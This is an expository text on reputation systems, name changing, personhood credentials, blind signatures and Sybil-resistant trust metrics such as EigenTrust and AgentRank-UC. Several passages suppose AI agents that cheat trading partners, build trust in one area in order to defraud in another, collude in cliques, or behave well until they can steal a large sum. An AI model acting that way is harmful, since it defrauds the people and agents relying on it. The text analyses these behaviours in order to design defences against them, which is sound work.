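When names are fixed, players can sustain cooperation by punishing only those who break the rule. The rule is to cooperate with newcomers and with veterans who followed it in the previous period, and to defect against veterans who broke it. Cheating raises a player's payoff by 1, whatever its partner does. If the cheater is still in the market in the next period, which has probability 1 − α, its new partner defects and the cheater's payoff falls by 2. The expected loss is therefore 2(1 − α), or 1.8 if α = 0.1, which is more than the gain from cheating. Rare mistakes do little damage because each one leads to only one player being punished for one period.

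The same rule fails when players can change names freely. A cheat takes a new identifier before the next period, and everybody cooperates with the apparent newcomer. The cheat gains 1 in every period and never loses the 2. Every other player can do the same.

Players could instead agree that after any defection, by anyone, they will all defect forever. A defector can't escape this punishment by taking a new name, because it falls on everyone. If nobody made mistakes, the threat would be enough to keep everyone cooperating. But a single accidental defection ends cooperation permanently, so the long-run average payoff is 0. Friedman and Resnick also thought somebody would probably destroy such a system for fun.

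Limiting the collective punishment to a few periods doesn't help in a large market. If 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, only about one period in 23,000 is free of mistakes, so the punishment would hardly ever stop.

### Paying your dues

Friedman and Resnick propose making a new name worth less than an old one. Under the rule they call "paying your dues", two veterans cooperate with each other, as do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability d. Because the rule calls for this defection, it doesn't count against the veteran. After one period the newcomer becomes a veteran too. A player who breaks the rule can expect everyone to defect against it, so it does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

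The probability d has to be just large enough to cancel the gain of 1 from cheating. A cheat is still in the market next period with probability 1 − α, now as a newcomer. With probability 1 − α it meets a veteran, whose defection costs it 2. With probability α it meets another newcomer, and it misses the extra 1 that it could have made as a veteran by exploiting that newcomer. In a large market without mistakes, cheating stops being profitable when

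(1 − α) × d × [2(1 − α) + α] = 1, which gives d = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

For α = 0.1, d is about 0.585, so veterans exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings.

The average payoff follows from d. Each of these defections turns payoffs of 1 and 1 into 2 and −1, so the pair loses 1 in total. In any period, a share α(1 − α) of all players are veterans facing a newcomer, and a fraction d of them defect. The average payoff is therefore

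1 − α(1 − α)d = 1 − α/(2 − α).

For α = 0.1 this is about 0.947, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

| Share of players leaving each period, α | Average stay | Chance that a veteran exploits a newcomer | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 51% | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 58% | 0.947 |
| 0.2 | 5 periods | 69% | 0.889 |

Each player loses only about half a unit over a whole stay, so the dues matter most where people come and go quickly. The dues also fall entirely at the start. With α = 0.1, a newcomer can expect a payoff of about −0.05 in its first period, while a veteran can expect about 1.06. The difference, 1.11, multiplied by the 0.9 chance of still being in the market, equals the gain of 1 from cheating.

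In real markets, newcomers' dues are usually milder than outright exploitation. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who send goods to established buyers at once but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear, and new sellers who have to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game *Magic*, a trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope that the veteran would send one back.

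In the model, every newcomer accepts a loss in the first period and stays, because the later periods more than make up for it, but real newcomers may give up. Friedman and Resnick retell a newspaper report about an online support group for some 400 parents of premature babies. A girl who said she was 15 had deceived the group for months. After the parents found out, many of them stopped posting, and the group had a coordinator check that its members really were parents. The suspicion put some newcomers off. An average payoff leaves out people who never join, so 0.947 may well understate the harm done by distrust.

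### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick proved that, for α below 0.3, no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone) in a large population with rare but persistent mistakes gives an average payoff substantially above 1 − α/(2 − α). This limit holds even though penalizing real newcomers for what cheats have done seems wasteful.

The first idea in the proof is that veterans must, on average, do better than newcomers by enough to stop a player from cheating and coming back under a new name. Even if newcomers owed dues only after a period in which somebody had cheated, they would almost always have to pay, because in a large population somebody slips in almost every period. More elaborate schemes have the same problem. One more defection among many barely changes the total, so players can't make their treatment of the next newcomers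 depend noticeably on any one person's conduct. A player thinking of cheating can therefore ignore how its defection will affect the way others treat it when it returns.

The second idea concerns how to create the gap between veterans' and newcomers' payoffs with the least loss in total payoff. Every defection lowers the population's total payoff by 1. When a veteran defects against a newcomer, the veteran gains 1 and the newcomer loses 2, which widens the gap. Defections between veterans lower veterans' payoffs, and a newcomer's defection against a veteran narrows the gap. Defections between newcomers lower newcomers' payoffs but don't raise veterans'. The dues rule already uses only the most efficient kind, defection by veterans against newcomers, and just enough of it to deter cheating.

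Friedman and Resnick point out that letting newcomers start with small stakes is less efficient than having them transfer something to veterans. When a new seller offers a discount, the buyer gets what the seller gives up, but when the seller may only make tiny sales at first, both lose the gains from larger ones. Outside the model, a buyer may still prefer small orders because they limit the loss if the new seller is malicious and doesn't care about its future payoff.

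The theorem requires a population large enough that at least one mistake is likely in each period. A dozen companies whose agents rarely err might do better with collective punishment. Players in the model also have a complete and accurate record of everyone's conduct, which few real systems provide.

### Entry fees

The operator of a system can make the dues explicit by charging for each new name. Players can then treat newcomers well, since a cheat has to pay again to escape its record. A fee is also less wasteful than a long registration procedure, because someone receives the money. The operator could share the fees among the players, so that those who keep one name get their money back on average. But Friedman and Resnick saw that refunds might tempt people to stay after they had lost interest, and that people who expected a short stay wouldn't recover their fee.

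If the operator keeps the fee, differences in wealth cause a more serious problem. Friedman and Resnick represent these differences with a number λ, so that a fee F feels like a loss of λF. In their example, α is 0.1, and λ is 1 for poor players and 0.01 for rich ones.

A rich player that cheats gains 1 but then has to buy a new name for a fee F, which is equivalent to a loss of only 0.01F for that player. To deter cheating, the fee has to be about 100, or about 111 if one counts the 10% chance that the cheat leaves before it needs a new name. A poor player stays for ten periods on average and earns at most about 1 in each, so it expects to earn at most about 10 in total and will not pay 100 to join.

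No single fee can both let the poor player in and deter the rich player from cheating. A fee of 5 would admit the poor player and deter it from cheating, but to the rich player it feels like 0.05, which it would willingly pay after every fraud. Fees between 10 and 100 are worse because they keep out the poor player without deterring the rich one.

Douceur's puzzles have the same weakness, since they work like a fee but take computing time instead of money. An operator could instead take a deposit that only offenders would lose, but then somebody has to decide who has offended. Simple fees need no such judge, which Friedman and Resnick regarded as an advantage.

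### What survives when successful strategies spread

Friedman and Resnick looked for rules that rational players would follow. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005), asked which strategies survive when more successful ones spread through a population.

They began with tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at the first meeting with a partner and then copies whatever the partner did last. It can compete against players who keep their names if they meet often enough. It loses easily to a whitewasher, who always defects and changes its name after each meeting. Every tit-for-tat player takes the whitewasher for a stranger and cooperates, so it receives the temptation payoff T every time. Tit-for-tat players also lose if they cooperate with strangers only some of the time, and avoid losing only if they never cooperate with strangers.

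Tit-for-tat becomes stable against this attack if each identity costs more than (T − R)/w, where R is the reward for mutual cooperation and w is the chance of another round. With Friedman and Resnick's payoffs and w = 0.9, the threshold is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which equals the gap between a veteran's and a newcomer's expected payoff under the dues rule. The two models differ in most other respects, but in both a new name has to cost slightly more than the gain from cheating once.

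Feldman and Chuang's second model relies on shared records. Each round pairs a donor with a recipient, and helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, b. Players called discriminators always help a recipient with a good record, and they help strangers with probability p. Feldman and Chuang found that discriminators can defeat whitewashers only if p is below one half, and even then not always. After the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff is p(b − c)/2, which is less than half of what it would be if everyone helped strangers. If p is 0, the whitewashers always lose, but eventually nobody helps anyone.

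That loss is far larger than the 5% in Friedman and Resnick's example, probably because the two models keep records differently. In Feldman and Chuang's model, a donor who turns a stranger away gets a bad record, even if the suspicion was reasonable. Distrust then spreads from strangers to the donors who refused them. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a veteran can exploit a newcomer without any mark on its record, and newcomers stop being strangers after one period. A designer who has to allow some distrust can therefore limit the damage by recording why an agent refused a request and by giving honest newcomers a quick way to establish themselves.

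The threshold of one half depends on the assumption that half of the players start with good records. Feldman and Chuang note that if all players do, discriminators can win with a higher p, and if none do, whitewashers always win.

### Changing names in the laboratory

These models describe what players would have to do, but people may behave differently. In *Identity changes and the efficiency of reputation systems*, Wibral (2015) tested this with 288 students in Bonn. In each of up to 20 rounds, a buyer with 10 units could send any part of them to a seller. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the seller decided how much to send back. Buyers then rated the seller as good, neutral or bad.

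In one version of the market, sellers kept their ratings throughout. In another, they could erase their ratings for free before a round and appear as new. A third version had no ratings. Some participants joined late in all three, so buyers who met a new seller in the second version couldn't tell whether the seller had just joined or had erased earlier ratings.

| Market | Average investment (out of 10) | Average return to the buyer |
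|---|---|---|
| Ratings, permanent identities | 7.04 | 61% |
| Ratings, changeable identities | 6.00 | 36% |
| No ratings | 5.16 | 16% |

Changeable identities made both sides less cooperative. Buyers invested nothing in 15% of rounds, compared with 8% when identities were permanent, and sellers kept everything after 15.3% of investments instead of 8.8%. The statistical evidence is moderate, since each version had only eight sessions. Wibral's comparison of session averages gave p-values of 0.09 for investment and 0.06 for returns, meaning that differences at least this large would arise by chance 9% and 6% of the time if changeable identities had no effect. A regression on the individual decisions gave stronger evidence for the fall in returns.

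It is less certain whether erasable ratings are better than none. Buyers' returns were more than twice as high with erasable ratings as without ratings, but the difference was not significant in some of Wibral's tests, and investment did not differ significantly in any of them.

Buyers did distrust new sellers, but too little to deter cheating. When sellers could change identities, buyers invested an average of 4.88 in a seller marked as new and 3.29 in one with one more bad rating than good. Sellers with that record gained by changing names, and 86% of them did. Under Friedman and Resnick's rule, buyers would have treated new sellers badly enough to cancel the gain from cheating and then changing names. The students' buyers put honest newcomers at part of the same disadvantage without fully removing the incentive to cheat. Sellers who kept most of the money and changed names earned more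 than those who shared fairly, whereas keeping most of the money did not lead to higher earnings when identities were permanent.

The experiment also separates distrust of newcomers from distrust of possible impostors. Wibral's regression estimates that buyers invested about 7.4 in a seller without ratings when identities were permanent and 5.5 when they were changeable. Buyers were quite willing to trust a new seller when they could be sure the seller was new.

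Experiments in which students play for about €12 over an hour are limited evidence of how agents that trade all day will behave. A program can also change its name faster and more often than Wibral's sellers, who changed theirs every 3.5 rounds on average.

An honest newcomer might try to overcome the suspicion by volunteering its real identity. *The Effect of Privacy Concerns on Social Network Formation* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2017) tested this choice in another laboratory experiment. Participants first decided whether to make a contribution that would benefit anyone they later linked with. Then, in groups of five, they could announce that they would reveal their real names, and after that everyone chose partners. Contributors who made the announcement formed fewer links than contributors who stayed anonymous, because they chose more carefully, but they earned more.

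Their protection was incomplete, since some people who had contributed nothing also gave their names and attracted partners. People who reveal their names also lose privacy, which matters a great deal to, say, a member of a support group for people with AIDS. Friedman and Resnick therefore proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. Each person can obtain only one for a given community, and it hides their real name. In their model, these identifiers restore full cooperation apart from mistakes, and veterans no longer have a reason to exploit newcomers.

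## Proving uniqueness without revealing identity

Friedman and Resnick use the word "arena" for the community in which a once-in-a-lifetime identifier is valid. An arena might be one marketplace, a game server or a group of support forums. An issuer checks the applicant's real identity, makes sure the person has not already registered for the arena, and certifies one pseudonym.

### Why one identifier works where a fee fails

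Players in Friedman and Resnick's market can still take ordinary names for free, but everybody defects against anyone who uses one. Holders of a once-in-a-lifetime identifier treat each other according to the earlier rule for fixed names, which punishes a cheat with one period of defection. The cheat still gains 1 and expects to lose 1.8, and switching to an ordinary name would only bring more defection.

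Entry fees failed because a sum large enough to deter a rich cheat kept poor players out. Here the penalty comes from the game itself, so it grows with the gain from cheating. A player whose payoffs are all 100 times as large gains 100 by cheating and expects to lose 180. Nobody has to pay to enter, so poor players can join.

The result depends on everyone refusing to cooperate with people who use ordinary names, so an honest person who can't get an identifier is treated like a cheat. It also depends on punishment being mild. Someone with only one identity for life can't start again after a mistake, so a permanent ban for a first offence could do honest members a lot of harm.

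### Signing a pseudonym without seeing it

If an issuer kept a secret list of who holds which pseudonym, a leak or a court order would expose everybody. Friedman and Resnick avoid this list by using a blind signature, which they compare to an envelope containing a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The issuer signs the outside, the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, and the applicant takes out a signed letter that the issuer has never read.

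Small numbers can illustrate the digital version. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33, the modulus. The issuer publishes 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 private. A number is a valid signature on a message if its cube leaves the message as the remainder. In this example, the message is the applicant's pseudonym, 5.

1. She picks a random blinding factor, 2, and cubes it to get 8. She multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer in a request signed with her real key.
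2. The issuer checks that she has not registered before, raises 7 to the power of 7 and returns the remainder, 28.
3. She divides 28 by her blinding factor and gets 14.
4. Anyone can check the signature. The cube of 14 is 2,744, which leaves 5.

The method works because raising a number to the power of 7 undoes cubing, so the 8 she mixed in becomes 2, which she can divide out. The issuer has seen 7 and 28, but not 5 or 14. It can't work out which message she used, because the message 10 with a blinding factor of 16 would also have produced 7.

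Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and calculate the private exponent from those factors, but a real modulus typically has more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor it.

Since the issuer can't read what it signs, it should use a separate key for each arena and never use that key for anything else. Its signature then means only that the holder has registered there once. But the applicant has to go back to the issuer for every new arena, and the issuer learns which arenas she joins. She may not want it to know, for example, that she joined a support group for people with AIDS.

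### Zero-knowledge proofs and one tag per arena

Anonymous credentials, which cryptographers first proposed in the 1980s, let a person enrol once and then prove a single fact about themselves wherever they like, such as being over 18. They commonly rely on zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

With the same small numbers, suppose the applicant wants to prove to a website that she has a signature on 5 without showing it the signature, 14. She picks a random number, 4, and sends the remainder of its cube, 31. The website then asks at random for either the number she picked or that number multiplied by her signature. If it asks for the number, she sends 4, and the website checks that 4 cubed leaves a remainder of 31. If it asks for the product, she sends 23, the remainder of 14 × 4, and the website checks that 23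 cubed leaves the same remainder as 5 × 31, which is also 23.

An impostor can prepare for either request but not for both, because anyone who knew both answers could divide one by the other and get the signature, 14. The website therefore catches an impostor half the time in each round, and after 20 rounds the chance of escaping is less than one in a million. The website learns nothing about the signature, because in each round it sees either a random number or the signature multiplied by a random number. The applicant has to pick a new random number for each round.

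This proof still reveals that her signature is on 5, so websites could share records and track her from one site to another. In practical systems, she proves something less specific. The issuer can publish a list of public keys, one for each person enrolled, and she proves that she knows the private key to one of them. One way is to run a proof for every key at once. She can choose the challenges for all the keys but one, which lets her fake those answers. The website's random number then determines the remaining challenge, which she can answer only with the matching private key, but the website can't tell which challenge that was.

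The website also can't tell whether two visits come from one person or two. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy called a nullifier, a tag for one person in one arena. A user's software calculates the tag from her secret and the arena's name, for instance by hashing them together, and proves that it did so correctly. She gets the same tag each time she registers in the same arena, so the website notices a second attempt. Her tag in another arena is different, and nobody can connect the two. The idea comes from electronic cash, where a repeated number exposed a coin that somebody had spent twice. A website that wants to allow three accounts per person can let her include the number 1, 2 or 3 in the calculation.

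### Proof of personhood

The mathematics limits each credential to one tag per arena, but someone still has to limit each person to one credential. Douceur thought large systems could hardly do without a central authority for this task. Blockchain developers call the task proof of personhood, in contrast to proof of work, where influence depends on computing power.

Adler and colleagues require that each issuer give a person at most one personhood credential, and that nobody be able to trace its use, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. The proposal relies on their claim that AI can't pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography. Enrolment should therefore depend at some point on an in-person event, such as the appointment where somebody got their passport.

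Issuers can check for duplicates in several ways, and all of them have gaps. Official documents exclude the roughly 850 million people who have none. Fingerprints or iris scans cover nearly everyone, but the applicant has to trust the scanning device and whoever stores the data. Existing members can vouch for new ones, but a person with two separate circles of friends may obtain two credentials.

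Another approach has everyone prove their uniqueness at the same time, which was also one of Douceur's conditions. People collect their credentials at "pseudonym parties", which are held simultaneously so that nobody can attend two. Idena, a blockchain project, does this online by giving all its members the same two minutes to solve picture puzzles. That works only as long as software can't solve the puzzles for them.

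Friedman and Resnick wanted a single issuer for each arena, because competing issuers would have to share their lists of applicants. They suggested auctioning the monopoly and auditing the winner. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that no issuer can set the terms alone, and accept that a person may then hold several credentials.

Each additional issuer gives every cheat another fresh start. In the earlier market, there were 95 honest newcomers and 5 cheats, and buyers needed at least 80% of new names to be honest. With four issuers, the cheats can use 20 names between them, and about 83% of new names are honest. With five issuers, they can use 25, and the share falls to 79%. This market can therefore have up to four issuers before buyers stop trusting newcomers.

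Several such systems were operating by 2026. The best known is World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity. A device called the Orb scans a person's iris, and the system compares the resulting code with those of everyone already registered. The project announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, according to Adler and colleagues, though some governments have restricted its data collection. British Columbia issues a similar credential. The systems have no common protocol.

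The case for personhood credentials rests mainly on their design and on invented scenarios. Adler and colleagues did not measure how much fraud the credentials would prevent. Adler and Hitzig were both at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity. Adler and colleagues' paper discloses his role in both companies and states that it endorses no particular system.

### Rented credentials, bad issuers and bad timing

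A credential shows that a person enrolled, but somebody else may be using it now. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever websites don't limit how often a credential can be used. People would sign in with their own credentials and hand the accounts to bots. Similarly, people already solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, for a fraction of a cent each.

Tags limit the damage because each person in the farm can supply only one account per website. However, they also make renting safer for the lender. Friedman and Resnick expected people to be very reluctant to lend out their real identities, but someone who never uses a particular marketplace loses little if a stranger gets their tag banned there. The rental price then works like an entry fee. If it is lower than the gain from cheating once, whitewashing becomes profitable again, and the richest cheats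 can afford the most identities.

Issuers can make credentials expire quickly or check from time to time that the original holder still has them, but both measures cause problems. A renewed credential has to produce the same tags as the old one, or every renewal would erase the holder's bad record. If the holder has lost her secret and the issuer kept no link between her and her credential, the issuer doesn't know which credential to cancel. Issuing a replacement may give her a second identity, but refusing may lock out an honest person. A short lifetime makes this less serious because she only has to wait until the lost credential expires.

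An issuer can also cheat by enrolling people who don't exist and using or selling their credentials, even if it can't trace honest holders. Privacy makes this hard to detect, because a false person's tag looks like any other. Auditors can compare the number of credentials with the enrolment records, but this only helps if the issuer hasn't forged the records too.

Excluding people takes less effort, since a hostile government can refuse credentials to dissidents. Anyone who expects the credential would then treat them as probable cheats. The main protection is to have additional issuers, which is a good reason to accept the extra fresh starts they allow.

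Even an honest issuer may be able to guess from the timing which person holds which pseudonym. If only one person enrolled this morning and one new pseudonym appears at noon, no cryptography can hide the connection. Friedman and Resnick advise waiting for a random length of time before using a new identifier. If 200 people enrol every day and each waits up to 30 days, a new pseudonym could belong to any of about 6,000 people. Adler and colleagues warn that an exact time of issue recorded in the credential could also identify the holder. Websites can still recognise visitors by their browsers, which the credential was not designed to prevent.

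### A thousand agents with one principal

Some people have good reasons to run a thousand agents, such as comparing prices or watching a thousand documents for changes. A rule of one account per person would prevent this if every agent needed its own account. A better rule is to let the principal use the key behind her tag to sign a delegation to each agent. Other participants can then see that the agents have the same principal without learning who she is.

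This is useful in an auction, where a buyer might send several agents with very low bids to make the seller think the item is worth little, or a seller might invent rival bidders to push the price up. If every bid carries its principal's tag, everyone can see when several bids come from the same principal. With such tags, readers on Moltbook could have counted the owners behind a vote instead of the agents.

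Showing that agents belong to the same principal can harm honest principals, because a competitor who can group all of a firm's purchases may work out what the firm is building. To limit this, a marketplace can make tags specific to each auction, so that they expose several bids from one principal in the same auction but don't connect its bids across auctions. The marketplace then can't use a cheat's tag to recognise it in the next auction.

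Personhood credentials also don't fit companies well. They certify a human being, so a firm whose agents all depend on one employee's credential has a problem when she leaves. The credentials don't show that anyone is supervising the agents either, and one person could hardly supervise a thousand of them.

The alternative is to link every agent to a principal whose name others can see. The two approaches work about equally well against crowds of fake participants, but they differ in what happens after a serious loss.

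| Situation | Anonymous credential with a tag | Visible principal |
|---|---|---|
| One principal votes with 1,000 agents | The site sees one tag and counts one vote | The site sees one name and counts one vote |
| A banned cheat returns | The old tag exposes it, unless it rents a new one | The name exposes it, unless it finds a front man |
| A buyer loses £5,000 to fraud | She can get the seller banned but doesn't know whom to sue | She can sue, if a court can reach the seller |
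| An employer looks for its staff in a support group | It finds pseudonyms | It finds names |

Adler and colleagues concede that many proposals for making people liable for their agents require the victim to identify the principal, which a personhood credential alone does not make possible. In the extended Coleman rule, a personhood credential and a visible principal can both raise q, the chance that a partner is honest, because cheating puts the partner's record at risk. Only a visible principal also lowers the loss l, by giving the victim someone to claim against.

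A buyer may not need the seller's name for a small purchase, since few people would go to court over £10. For a large purchase, a bank's guarantee could cover the loss without revealing the seller's name to the buyer. The issuer could also keep a sealed record of who holds each pseudonym and open it if a court ordered it to. But this would give up the requirement that nobody can trace a credential's use, and holders would have to trust both the issuer and the courts.

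### The dispute over anonymity

Defenders of anonymity point to people who would otherwise not speak or take part. Friedman and Resnick mention whistle-blowers, political dissidents, people with stigmatised diseases and people who don't want others gossiping about what they buy. The US Supreme Court has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". South Korea, by contrast, required large websites to verify the identity of everyone who posted, until its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012.

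The case for accountability also rests on protecting vulnerable people. Friedman and Resnick retell a report of a woman who joined an online group for people with eating disorders and invented an illness and an abusive boyfriend. After the members found her out, she moved to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last reported to be claiming that she was dying of AIDS. The members she deceived had joined because they were vulnerable, and expelling her from one group did not protect the next.

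A once-in-a-lifetime identifier that covered all these groups would have let them warn each other without learning her name. Friedman and Resnick therefore argue that some gains in accountability require no loss of anonymity. They acknowledge that someone still has to decide how broad to make the arena. A broad arena carries a bad record to more places, but it also links activities that honest people want to keep separate. A member of Alcoholics Anonymous may not want his comments there linked to his other writing, and someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys would probably prefer to use a different name for each.

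Whether personhood credentials increase or reduce privacy depends on what they replace. They reveal very little compared with uploading a passport. But they are a new obstacle on a forum that used to let anyone in, and people who don't believe the promise of anonymity may stop speaking freely there even if the cryptography is sound. Dishonest websites could also exploit confusion about the credentials by asking users for a photo of their passport "to renew your credential".

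Making the credential voluntary helps less than it seems to, because once most trustworthy principals show one, others start to wonder why the rest don't. Adler and colleagues expect this effect and count it as a benefit, since it makes agents without a credential look suspicious. But the same suspicion falls on a refugee without papers or someone who distrusts every available issuer, so for them the credential is required in practice.

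A pseudonym can't provide a remedy against someone who doesn't plan to come back. A ban deters a seller who hopes to trade for years, but a malicious agent that behaves well until it can steal £50,000 has little further use for its identity. A visible name deters such an agent only if its principal has assets others can seize or a reputation they can damage, and a determined thief may use somebody else's name. The argument for guarantees or named principals is much stronger where a single theft can be that large than in support groups, votes and small trades, where the main danger is a cheat who keeps returning.

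## Reputation as a reason to behave well

When an agent can't easily replace its identifier, other agents can keep a record of its conduct. Its reputation is a summary of that record, which others use to decide whether to deal with it. In a 2009 survey, Hoffman et al. noted that reputation helps participants decide whom to trust and deters dishonesty. A system may achieve one of these effects without the other.

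### Signal and threat

Reputation can work as a signal of quality. If a translation agent garbled 30 of its last 100 documents, it will probably garble some of the next ones, and customers can go elsewhere. This works even if the translator doesn't know it is being rated. But the ratings have to be truthful and comparable, and whatever is behind the name has to stay the same. The last condition is harder to meet for agents than for people, because an owner can replace an agent's model overnight and keep its name.

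Reputation can also work as a threat of lost business. Suppose the translator could do good work but would save computing costs by returning a rough draft. It will still do good work if customers find out about poor work, act on what they learn, and bring enough future business to outweigh the saving. The threat won't improve the work of a translator that is already doing its best. In the extended Coleman rule, a signal gives an agent a better estimate of q, the chance that its partner is honest, while a threat raises q itself.

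Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, worked out when the threat is strong enough in a donation game like Feldman and Chuang's, where the donor gives up c to provide the recipient with a larger benefit b. After each round, the two switch roles and move on to new partners. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can't repay or punish the donor. A donor that refuses saves c now, but if others hear of it and refuse in turn, it loses b in the next round. Cooperation can last when γ ≥ c/b, where γ is the weight an agent gives to the next round, for example the chance that there will be one. If the donor gives up 1 and the recipient gains 5, γ has to be only 0.2.

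This works only if others find out how an agent behaved. Zhu and colleagues prove that when only the donor and recipient see the donor's choice, self-interested agents always refuse. The agents also refuse if everyone knows which round is the last, because nobody has a reason to give in that round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Public messages from recipients can sustain cooperation under the same condition as a complete public record, γ ≥ c/b. However, if every donor ignores the messages or every recipient lies, universal refusal is also an equilibrium.

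### How EigenTrust combines ratings

Most agents have dealt with only a few others, so they have to rely on ratings from strangers, who may be lying. EigenTrust, which a Stanford team published in 2003 to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks, gives more weight to ratings from agents that are themselves trusted.

Each agent i first subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with agent j from its satisfactory ones to get a local score, s(i, j). It counts negative scores as zero and divides by the total:

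c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / Σₖ max(s(i, k), 0).

Every agent therefore has exactly one unit of trust to distribute, however many good deals it claims to have had. The matrix C contains these normalised ratings, with one row for each agent that gives them. The algorithm also needs a list p of pre-trusted agents, such as the network's founders, with weights that add up to 1. It then calculates a trust score for everyone by repeating

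t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

until the scores in t stop changing. In each round, a share a of all trust returns to the pre-trusted agents, and the rest follows the ratings.

Suppose A gives 0.9 of its trust to B and 0.1 to a cheat that once served A well. B gives all its trust to A. The cheat has a partner, and the two rate only each other.

If a = 0, some of A's trust goes to the cheat in every round and none comes back. If A and B start with half the trust each, they have 35% left between them after 20 rounds and about 0.5% after 100. The cheat and its partner end up with all the trust, although A, the only honest agent that rated the cheat, gave it just a tenth of its own.

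Now let a = 0.2, with p split equally between A and B. Their scores settle where

t(A) = 0.8 × t(B) + 0.1 and t(B) = 0.8 × 0.9 × t(A) + 0.1.

The solution gives A 42.5% of the trust and B 40.6%. The cheat gets 9.4% and its partner 7.5%, about 17% together. Inventing a thousand more partners would not increase that 17%, because all of it originally comes from A's rating.

This protection depends on which agents are in p. If p gave all four agents an equal share, the pair would hold 58%. Somebody therefore has to identify a few honest agents before the calculation starts.

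### False praise, slander and exit

The cheat's partner in the example gives it false praise. If the cheat had no partner and rated nobody, so that its trust went back to A and B in equal shares, it would score only 3.9%. One invented partner raises its score to 9.4%. The pre-trusted agents limit this attack, but the cheat still gains from it.

Slander is false criticism, for instance of a competitor. EigenTrust resists it fairly well because negative scores count as zero, so the worst an attacker can do to an honest agent is to give it no trust. But as a result, an agent treats another that has cheated it 50 times the same way as a complete stranger. Systems that average all ratings do record bad conduct, but a slanderer can lower an honest agent's average.

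Last-mile betrayal is profitable when an agent can steal more than its reputation is worth. Suppose a seller's reputation earns it £10 a week, and the seller has a 90% chance of staying in business from each week to the next. Its reputation is then worth £90 in expected future earnings, so it has little reason to steal £50 but a good reason to take a £200 advance payment and disappear. A better reputation makes the problem worse if it persuades customers to pay more in advance. Customers can best protect themselves by keeping what they risk at any one time below what the seller would lose by leaving.

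An agent can sometimes exploit its reputation without leaving the network. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that a single score for all activities lets an agent earn trust by behaving well in one area and use it to cheat in another. They propose a version of EigenTrust with separate but connected scores for different topics. So far, the evidence for it comes from simulations. Separate scores also disadvantage honest agents, since a reliable translator that starts selling data analysis benefits less from its record.

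### What resistance to Sybil attacks costs

A reputation formula that treats everyone alike can't solve the problem of false praise. A reputation function is Sybilproof if an agent can never gain by inventing identities, and Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric function has this property. A function is symmetric, as the computer scientist Traupman puts it, if reputations stay the same when someone relabels the participants, so that they depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who gave them.

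An attacker can exploit a symmetric reputation function by copying the whole market. If 100 agents have rated each other, the attacker creates 100 new names and has them give each other the same ratings. The function can't distinguish the two groups, so the copy of the best-rated agent gets the same score as the original.

Asymmetric functions start from particular agents. EigenTrust does this through p, but it isn't Sybilproof, as the cheat's gain from a partner shows. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which functions based on paths or flows are Sybilproof. One such function treats each rating as a pipe with a limited capacity and measures how much trust can flow from the deciding agent to the agent it is considering. In the example, A's pipe to the cheat has a capacity of 0.1. The cheat can build any number of pipes among its own identities, but no more than 0.1 of trust can reach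 them from A or B.

*AgentValve* (2026) applies this idea to payments between agents. If a buyer's agent converts a global score directly into a decision to pay, the score doesn't limit how much the buyer can lose. Adding a flow limit caps the loss, because invented identities can't increase the total credit that honest agents extend to the attacker's part of the network.

Resisting attacks this way means losing information. Five hundred satisfied customers count for nothing if no chain of ratings connects them to the buyer, and a chain carries only as much trust as its weakest rating allows. An honest newcomer has no incoming ratings. Each buyer also has to calculate its own scores, so there is no longer a single public one. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks in which agents do work for each other, such as file-sharing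 networks, and concludes that resisting what it calls strongly beneficial Sybil attacks requires stronger conditions than Cheng and Friedman's.

### A Sybil test for ranking agents

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, designed a ranking called AgentRank-UC for marketplaces where agents hire each other. It combines how often others use an agent with how well the agent performs. The usage score x follows the same formula as EigenTrust, with a matrix P of each agent's calls to the others:

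x = αPᵀx + (1 − α)v.

Here α corresponds to 1 − a, and v to the list of pre-trusted agents. A competence score y has the same form but gives more weight to calls that were successful, fast, cheap and safe. The final score is proportional to xᵐ × y¹⁻ᵐ, where m sets the importance of usage. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a popular agent that performs poorly ranks lower than it would under a simple average.

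Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that a group of colluding agents can't hold more than α + (1 − α)v(S) of the usage score, where v(S) is the group's share of v. This guarantee is weak, since with α = 0.8 the limit is 80% even when v includes no colluders.

They also tested the ranking in a simulation with a clique of 5 to 10 mediocre agents that mostly called each other. Under a ranking based on usage alone, the clique held 14–17% of the total score, depending on the task. AgentRank-UC reduced this to 11–12%. Competence alone reduced it to 8–9%, so including usage made the ranking worse against this attack. If the simulated market had 100 agents, as in their first experiments, an equal share would have been 5–10%, slightly less than the clique received under AgentRank-UC.

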